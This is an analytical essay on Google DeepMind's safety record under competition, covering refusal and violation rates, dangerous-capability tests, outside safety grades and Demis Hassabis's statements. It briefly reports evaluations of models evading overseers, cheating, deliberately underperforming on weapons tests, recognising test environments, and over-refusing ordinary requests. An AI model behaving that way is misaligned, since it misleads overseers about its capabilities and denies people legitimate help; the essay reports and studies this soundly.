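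The large gain in following instructions supports this account. But only Google has seen the flagged answers, and the card doesn't define "egregious". Google had also measured the regression by the general release and judged it acceptable. Since a chatbot that won't help a novelist is a poor product, a company under no pressure might have made the same decision.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the memo having changed Google's practice. In the April and May model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google listed the main safety limitations as excessive refusals, which Brin had complained about, and the tone of the model's answers. In the June card for Flash, published within four months of his complaint, Google listed only tone.

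The order of events doesn't prove that the memo caused the change. A year earlier, after its image generator failed, Google had admitted that Gemini was too cautious, so its staff already had reason to reduce refusals before Brin's memo. Seven weeks is long enough to adjust the later stages of a model's training, but Google may have planned the change months before. Settling the question would require an internal document that set a new target for refusals, or an account from someone who worked on refusals.

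Gemini 2.5 Pro also came out that spring, and its violations went down. But Google compared it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model a generation older than 2.0 Flash, the baseline for 2.5 Flash. The drop is therefore weaker evidence against the memo's influence, since 2.5 Pro could have fewer violations than 1.5 Pro and still have more than the model just before it.

The later model cards are stronger evidence against a lasting change. If Google had permanently accepted more violations in exchange for fewer refusals, Gemini 3 Pro's violation rate on text should have risen again, but it fell. Gemini 3 Flash reversed part of the increase seen in 2.5 Flash. Adding the changes together puts 3 Flash's violation rate 5.6 points above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash on text and 10.6 points above it on images. These totals are very rough, since the test changed in between and Google updated 2.5 Flash again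 in September 2025.

The figures also don't follow Google's place in the model rankings. They barely moved in February 2026, when Google regained first place. In August, when Google was far behind and close to its lowest rank, Google DeepMind reported changes of about one point for Gemini 3.7 Flash, too small to mean much. Except for 2.5 Flash, which was looser, the results fit the prediction that Google would protect the safety work its customers can see.

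### The approach to dangerous capabilities

Google's models have come steadily closer to the critical capability levels in its frontier risk evaluations. In spring 2025, each version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main cyberattack benchmark. That November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, apparently on the same set. It had also added harder challenges, and reported that the model solved none of them from start to finish.

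On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73 against a human reference of 1. By February 2026, Google DeepMind had published scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human solution. Its average score was still below the alert threshold, because a model can do well on separate tasks without being able to automate research.

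When a model's results are closer to the critical level, the verdict depends more on judgement. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some experts got accurate, usable information from it at every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level, because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards certain details. That decision may well be right, but a determined attacker might also know how to steer the model, and a company eager to launch has an incentive to interpret such a result favourably.

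In the same card, Google ruled out that the model had reached the tracked level for weapons, even though it had reached the alert threshold for the critical level, which is supposed to be higher. Both statements can be true if the levels describe different abilities, but Google doesn't explain this in the card, and an outsider can't tell how close the model was to the critical level.

### From a six-page card to a report of more than 90 pages

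About two of the six pages in the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered safety. They contained five automated comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a list of the types of tests Google ran, and short descriptions of known weaknesses and safeguards, but no results on dangerous capabilities.

The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is at least 15 times as long and covers four areas of severe risk in detail. It has about 12 pages on weapons, 7 on cyberattack and 15 on harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause serious harm. About 30 more pages cover loss of control, including whether Argon could evade its overseers or speed up AI research. They also assess alignment by testing whether the model cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or does more than the user asked.

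The report has more pages on loss of control than on weapons and cyberattacks combined, although customers see little of that risk. But page counts are a poor measure of effort, and laws now require some of this reporting.

Google compares Argon with the critical capability levels in each area, and for weapons and loss of control it also uses the lower tracked levels. It found that Argon did not significantly speed up the AI research process from start to finish. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. On that finding, Argon falls short of the critical level in this area. For weapons and cyberattack, the much smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash had already reached the alert thresholds in August. Argon is the flagship of a newer generation, so it probably came at least as close to the critical levels.

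The chapters on weapons, cyberattack and manipulation each have a section on independent testing, while the assessment of AI research has none. Google had used outside testers before, but their work is now easier to find in its documents. In May 2025 Google wrote that it had no expert-graded test of its own for chemical risks and that outside testers, whom it did not name, covered chemistry.

Google also discusses several limits of its methods. One section of the Argon report covers whether the model recognised a weapons test and deliberately did badly, which would make it look safer than it is. Another sets out the assumptions behind the conclusion on loss of control. These concerns are realistic, since Gemini 3.7 Flash could already tell when it was in a testing environment, though it couldn't get around the restrictions there. Google acknowledged in August that its manipulation tests might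 not reveal everything a model can do.

Comparing a model card with a full report exaggerates the improvement, because Google has always meant them for different purposes. The change also came in stages, since Google had already published a separate document on severe risks for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025).

Google's newer documents on Gemini give much more detail about the tests but less about who had the power to act on them. In the 2025 cards for Gemini 2.5, Google wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the test data and "made release decisions". The Gemini 3 Pro card mentions only "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before the release and doesn't identify who conducted them.

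### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since late 2024. It is also an advocate, and organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026.

For that edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a survey, which Google DeepMind completed. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how to weight them. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

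| Edition | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | D+ | C | D+ | F | D− |
| July 2025 | C− (1.76) | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
| December 2025 | C | C+ | C+ | D | D |
| July 2026 | C (2.01) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

The numbers in brackets are on a scale where an A is worth 4. Google was slightly ahead of OpenAI in the first edition and has trailed it since the second. The Future of Life Institute announced the change in the headline of a press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). But Google's grade improved in the second edition, and its gaps to its rivals have narrowed. It trailed Anthropic by 0.88 and OpenAI by 0.34 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and now trails them by 0.65 and 0.27.

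Google's best grade in July 2026 was a B− for information sharing. It got a C+ for risk assessment, Cs for current harms and its safety framework, a C− for governance and a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling systems more capable than people. No company did well on existential safety. The December 2025 edition gave Ds and Fs in that area, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found the lack of a plan "jarring" in companies pursuing superintelligence.

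The reviewers' criticisms of Google mostly concern its rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they accused Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google appoint an executive risk officer, submit to independent audits, and name the internal body that can stop a release without executives' approval. The institute credits Google with strong watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated material, and with extending its framework to cover manipulation and models used inside the company.

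These grades are weak evidence about competitive pressure. Anthropic depends far more than Google on having the best model, yet it has come first in every edition. If pressure alone determined safety practice, the ranking should be closer to the reverse. Google also kept the same grade, C, from December 2025, shortly after it took the lead, to July 2026, when it had fallen behind. The panel saw evidence only up to 3 June, so the latest grade doesn't reflect the Argon report, the restricted releases that autumn or the transfer of the responsibility team.

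### How disclosure affects the grades

Ten of the 37 indicators come under information sharing, and several of these have little to do with how a model behaves, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could test its models very carefully and still lose marks on both.

Disclosure also affects the grades for testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies reported about their tests for weapons-related capabilities. It describes Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. A company that ran ten good tests but published only three would look less careful than one that ran five and published them all.

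Google could therefore earn a better grade by publishing more, without changing its tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. But the emphasis on disclosure is partly deliberate. The Future of Life Institute says competition may reward profit over safety, and that it wants to offset this by making companies' practices visible and comparable. The imitation model also predicts that greater visibility would have this effect.

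### A rating based on using the product

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tests Gemini itself. In September 2025 it rated both the version for children under 13 and the version for teenagers "High Risk". Its report *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) concludes that both seemed to be the adult chatbot with some safety features added, and that children need a product designed for them from the start. The group has also rated ChatGPT a moderate risk and Meta AI unacceptable.

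The more detailed assessment, Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025), credits Google with getting some things right. Its main criticisms are that the teenagers' version lacked mental health support and that its protections were inconsistent when teenagers needed them most. Google replied that it had safeguards for users under 18 and had added more after finding that some answers weren't working as intended.

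Google's own results on child safety look much better. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash all met the child safety standards it requires before a launch. The two assessments could both be right, because they cover different risks. Google's content policies define child safety as preventing sexual abuse and exploitation, and a chatbot can meet that standard while missing signs that a 14-year-old is in distress.

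Google probably saved time and money by adapting its adult chatbot instead of building one for children, and competition encourages such shortcuts. But Common Sense Media assessed the product and did not investigate why Google built it that way, and a company without rivals would also have wanted those savings.

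## Demis Hassabis's public warnings compared with his conduct

Demis Hassabis warned against haste in AI before ChatGPT came out, and then ran Google DeepMind, the laboratory that had to catch up with it. Most of his statements have known dates, so they can be compared with what the laboratory was doing at the time.

### From caution to "wartime"

In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. TIME published the interview as *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023) on 12 January, after ChatGPT's release, so readers could easily have taken his remarks as a complaint about OpenAI. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, confirms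 that Hassabis made them before the release.

DeepMind's conduct was consistent with Hassabis's public warnings. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says that DeepMind and Anthropic were both reluctant to release chatbots because they gave toxic or made-up answers, according to a summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026).

At the end of April 2023, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Phillips (2026) writes in *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users* that Hassabis then cut back exploratory research, stopped publishing important work that rivals could copy, and shifted the laboratory from pure science towards engineering. The same quotation appears in *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis gave Mallaby more than 30 hours of interviews on the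 condition that he could veto direct quotes, so he presumably let this one stand and may have struck out others.

*CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported on 3 May that Hassabis thought human-level AI might be just a few years away. That same month he signed a statement that ranked the threat of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, although he says he is not in the "pessimistic" camp (Milmo, 2023, *Hope or horror?*). Someone can believe that a technology is dangerous and still compete to build it. But signing the statement did not commit Google DeepMind to any particular precaution, whereas the "wartime" decisions changed what its staff worked on.

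### What he said about the race in 2025 and 2026

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules work only when most nations agree to them, and that otherwise countries would compete. He had no specific plan for getting that agreement. Earlier that month, he had co-signed Google's announcement that it was dropping its list of banned military uses.

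In an interview that TIME published that April, Hassabis said the two main dangers were that criminals or hostile states would use AI to do harm, and that people would lose control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He thought nobody could yet say how large the second danger was, since leading experts disagreed. He wanted to measure the risk and deal with it in advance "rather than after the fact". He told Perrigo that the lack of common standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers kept him up at night.

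A month later he shared a stage with Brin, who said that Google fully intended Gemini to be the first AGI.

Hassabis criticised the race more openly in 2026. In April he argued that the commercial contest between chatbots wasn't the most important one, and that AI's developers "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." (Fortune, 2026). In June he told an audience at Stanford that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, and he called for regulation quick enough to keep up (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’* (Baird, 2026) profiled DeepMind's in-house philosopher for The Guardian that month. In the Chinese version, *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (虎嗅网, 2026), Hassabis concedes that today's fierce competition departs from his original plan, in which he had hoped to weigh each step more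 carefully.

That plan was to gather the best AI researchers into one team, which people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. It failed early. By Mallaby's account, Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI. If this was the board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind, it met at least once, which DeepMind had refused to confirm.

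### How his forecasts moved

Hassabis has become more confident that AGI is near. Fast Company's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026) reported in May that he expected it by 2030. Particle.news' *DeepMind Chief Says AGI Could Arrive Around 2030 and Urges Rapid Preparation* reported that he said 2030, give or take a year, at Stanford in early June. His shortest forecast comes from an October interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which 程 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*.

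| Date | His forecast | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | could be "just a few years" | no clear date |
| April 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2025 | just after 2030 | early 2030s |
| May 2026 | by 2030 | 2030 at the latest |
| Early June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| Late June 2026 | three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

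Part of this change reflects only the passage of time. The last forecast came eighteen months after the one in April 2025, so if his expected dates had stayed the same, "five to ten years" would have become three and a half to eight and a half. He said two to three, which made his earliest date about a year and a half sooner and his latest five and a half years sooner. The larger shift in the latest date suggests that he no longer expects slow progress.

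Hassabis doesn't seem to have reached that conclusion by lowering his standard. In April 2025 his test was whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew. In the 2026 version, an AI that knows only pre-1901 science has to work out Einstein's 1905 results without help. That may be a little easier, but it is still much harder than doing most paid work as well as a person.

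### The plan of July 2026

Hassabis wrote in an essay published on 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that AGI was probably "only a few short years away" and that the risks on the way to it needed urgent action. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems, but only if they gave themselves "the time and space", and he said that the field and society were not doing so. He blamed an intense commercial and geopolitical race.

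The proposal has five parts:

1. The United States sets up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would pay most of the cost.
2. The body chooses benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. Weaker models, for instance from start-ups or universities, are exempt.
3. Laboratories voluntarily share frontier models before release. The body tests them for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for deception, and for attempts to get round safety guardrails. It revises the tests about every three months and eventually writes its own secret ones, so that developers can't train a model to pass.
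4. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

The last part is the closest he has come to stating conditions for slowing down. Everyone would slow down together, and an outside body would arrange it. He doesn't say who would decide when to slow down, what evidence they would need, or whether a company could refuse.

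The third part is a review before release. Hassabis's essay says "up to 30 days" before, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would technically be taking part. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead describes the review as starting at least 30 days before a release.

In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an Axios interview published with the essay, Hassabis called recent AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months the same abilities, and worse ones, might be in openly downloadable models that no government could control. He wanted the watchdog running by the end of the year, and had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials. His proposal was partly a response to Anthropic's experience in June, when an export-control order froze its most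 powerful models overnight and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

Altman and Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. So did David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who has usually opposed regulating technology. Praise from competitors suggests that the plan would not burden them much, but also that Hassabis had found something they might accept.

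Critics objected to the model he had chosen. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry set on racing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. FINRA's record gives the critics some support. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises on investors' lawsuits counted at least 13 firms that qualified.

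According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, it is also unclear why China would heed an American standards body. The United States can use access to its market as leverage over a Chinese company that wants American customers but, as Kahn points out, not over a government that builds a model for its own military.

### After he gave up daily control

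Three weeks after the essay, Hassabis told staff that he was handing over the running of the laboratory. He wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", which he had said, in almost the same words, the whole field lacked. In the same note (Pichai and Hassabis), he hoped that AGI would go well for humanity and predicted that Google would lead ("I firmly believe we will"), and he seems to see no conflict between the two.

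In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested slowing the release of frontier models for safety without fully stopping development. Hassabis replied on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That month DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, which studies AGI's effects on society. Hassabis leads it with Manyika and Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder. Legg told the Financial Times that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety.

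By late October Hassabis's emphasis had changed again, and he was noticeably less favorable to regulation than in July. According to 程's summary of the *Wall Street Journal* interview, he said it would be a mistake to regulate now what people don't yet fully understand, because that would almost certainly produce bad rules, which do more harm than none. This is a translation of a summary, so the exact wording may be off.

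### Release pace

Hassabis's public warnings matched DeepMind's conduct most closely before ChatGPT, when the laboratory was reluctant to release chatbots. Since then, there is no public account of him delaying a Gemini model on safety grounds, and the long delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro happened because it was weak at coding.

On 21 July, the week after the essay, Google announced three new models, including one built to find and patch software flaws. Google released that model only to governments and trusted partners, the kind of care Hassabis had asked for. The other two were a cheaper Flash model and an update to an existing model. Kahn mentions no outside review of either before release, though they might well have been too weak to count as frontier models under the plan.

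Google could have begun the voluntary stage without a standards body by promising in July to give each flagship model to government testers 30 days before release and to publish the dates. Kavukcuoglu was making the decisions by that autumn, when Google took part in the American government's voluntary testing of Gemini 4 Carbon. The public doesn't know how long the testers had.

### Disclosure

The gap between Hassabis's words and conduct is hardest to excuse on disclosure. In the essay, he says that every frontier laboratory should publish model cards with technical details. Yet Google took 22 days to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. Google had still not published the results of that model's tests for dangerous capabilities on 27 April 2025, when TIME published his remark about dealing with risks ahead of time.

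Competitive pressure doesn't explain the late model card very well. A model card contains little that competitors could use, and Google had the staff to write one on time. It could have published the card on release day without delaying the model.

Hassabis's record on publishing research is harder to judge. In February 2025 he told Axios that Google had "published almost all of our innovations", citing the transformer and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. That was a fair description of the past. But according to Phillips, Hassabis had stopped publishing the most important work two years earlier, and within two months of his remark the Financial Times reported six-month embargoes on papers. Someone who feared a race might have good reason to hold back research that makes models more powerful, since rivals who can't copy it will move more slowly. The reported reason, though, is that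 Google wanted to keep its advantage. Outsiders can't tell from the absence of a paper which motive led Google to withhold it.

Hassabis also wants laboratories to keep a model's written reasoning readable to people. According to 赵, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan described a worrying decline in the readability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in one of the institute's first essays, and argued that competition could weaken a company's incentive to stay transparent. They thought regulation could help. The argument is sound and applies to the whole industry, but the essay's example was a model from OpenAI, a rival.

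### Support for binding rules

Hassabis has been fairly consistent in calling for common rules, although his proposals have become more modest. In 2025 he said that rules had to be international, but in 2026 he proposed an American body and hoped that other countries would follow. This may only be realism, given that the United States and Britain had refused to sign even a non-binding declaration in Paris.

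Hassabis's plan would initially require less of companies than the main alternative. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews and might later make them compulsory. The October interview doesn't strictly contradict his plan. If nobody yet knows how to test these systems well, it makes sense to develop the tests before writing them into law.

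Hassabis's own timetable could leave little time to use the rules before AGI arrives. If the body had opened at the end of 2026, as he hoped, and had needed a year to show that its tests worked, compulsory testing would begin in 2028 at the earliest. Under his most recent forecast, AGI could arrive late that year. That would leave less than a year of compulsory testing beforehand, and none if Congress took as long as it usually does.

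### Four explanations

Hassabis may sincerely fear what AI could do and believe that no single laboratory can stop the race. His defenders can point to the November 2022 interview, given when he was still practising the caution he advised, and to his willingness to call the race harmful while competing in it. If Google had stopped in 2023, OpenAI would have carried on, and Hassabis would have had less say over how anyone built AGI. A careful laboratory that drops out makes nobody safer in the race model either, because only the winner's precautions matter there.

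*Book review* doubts that the race was ever unavoidable. It notes that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today, and suspects that people cite China to justify a contest they want for other reasons. A more basic problem with this explanation is that it covers only precautions that take time, so it can't account for a late model card.

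Or he may think that the most careful developer should be in front, because a laboratory with a lead can wait. This would explain how he could ask for caution and promise victory in the same note, and it fits his early hope of a single team. But OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way. Musk helped to start it partly because he feared that Google would control powerful AI, and the result was a second competitor. The argument also depends on Google being the most careful developer, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have ranked it behind both Anthropic and OpenAI since July 2025. Google's leads in the winter of 2025–26 were the best opportunity to act on this belief, and there is no sign that he used them to slow anything down, though they were short and narrow.

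A third possibility is that he lacked the power to do more. AGI needs an amount of computing power that only a few companies have, and Perrigo observes that this gives Google leverage over him. When he sold DeepMind, he obtained a pledge that its AI would never serve military purposes, but Google now sells it to armed forces. In his August note, he wrote that Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had been in charge of Gemini "for a while", which supports reports that he had stepped back from it long before.

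The idea that Hassabis was overruled fits 2026 much better than 2023, when by Phillips's account the wartime measures were his own. He has not presented himself as having been overruled, either. When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised on military work to build AGI, he answered, "No, I don't think so". He said that the world had become more dangerous and that nothing had changed about Google's principles, although Google had just removed its list of banned uses. An executive who had been overruled might still say that publicly. As a Nobel laureate whom any rival would have hired, Hassabis could also have threatened to leave, but nobody has reported that he did.

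The least flattering explanation is that the warnings help Google, since common rules and a slowdown suit a company that is behind. In July 2026, when Google's flagship was late, Hassabis proposed a body that could arrange a slowdown, and in September, when Google ranked seventh, he backed Amodei's idea. By late October Google was level with the leaders again, and he was warning against premature regulation. A company also advertises its product when it says the product may transform civilisation, even if it adds that the product may be dangerous. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Hassabis claimed AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030".

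The timing suggests self-interest, but three statements are a small sample, and each had another obvious prompt: the order against Anthropic before July, Amodei's proposal in September, and a rush of draft laws by October. Self-interest also explains the 2022 warning poorly, since Hassabis had nothing to gain then from slowing OpenAI's unreleased chatbot. His plan also exempts small competitors, which a plan written to shut them out would be unlikely to do.

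These explanations can overlap. A man may believe what he says and also work for a company that profits from it. Some evidence would still help to separate them:

- Internal records of release decisions. If Hassabis had asked for a delay on safety grounds and lost, that would support the view that he lacked power. If he never asked, both that view and the claim of deep concern would look weaker.
- What Google's lobbyists told legislators about particular bills while he was calling for rules. A company that opposed in private what its laboratory's head praised in public would lend weight to Levy's charge, unless Hassabis had objected.
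- What he says while Google is ahead. A call for a slowdown that cost Google its own lead would be very hard to explain as self-interest, and it is what someone who wanted a careful developer in front should do.
- Whether he now criticises Google. He no longer answers for Gemini's schedule, so the demands of that job can't be what keeps him quiet. An institute essay as blunt about a Gemini release as Shah and Dragan's was about Astra would count in his favour, though as Alphabet's chief scientist he still works for the company that he would be criticising.
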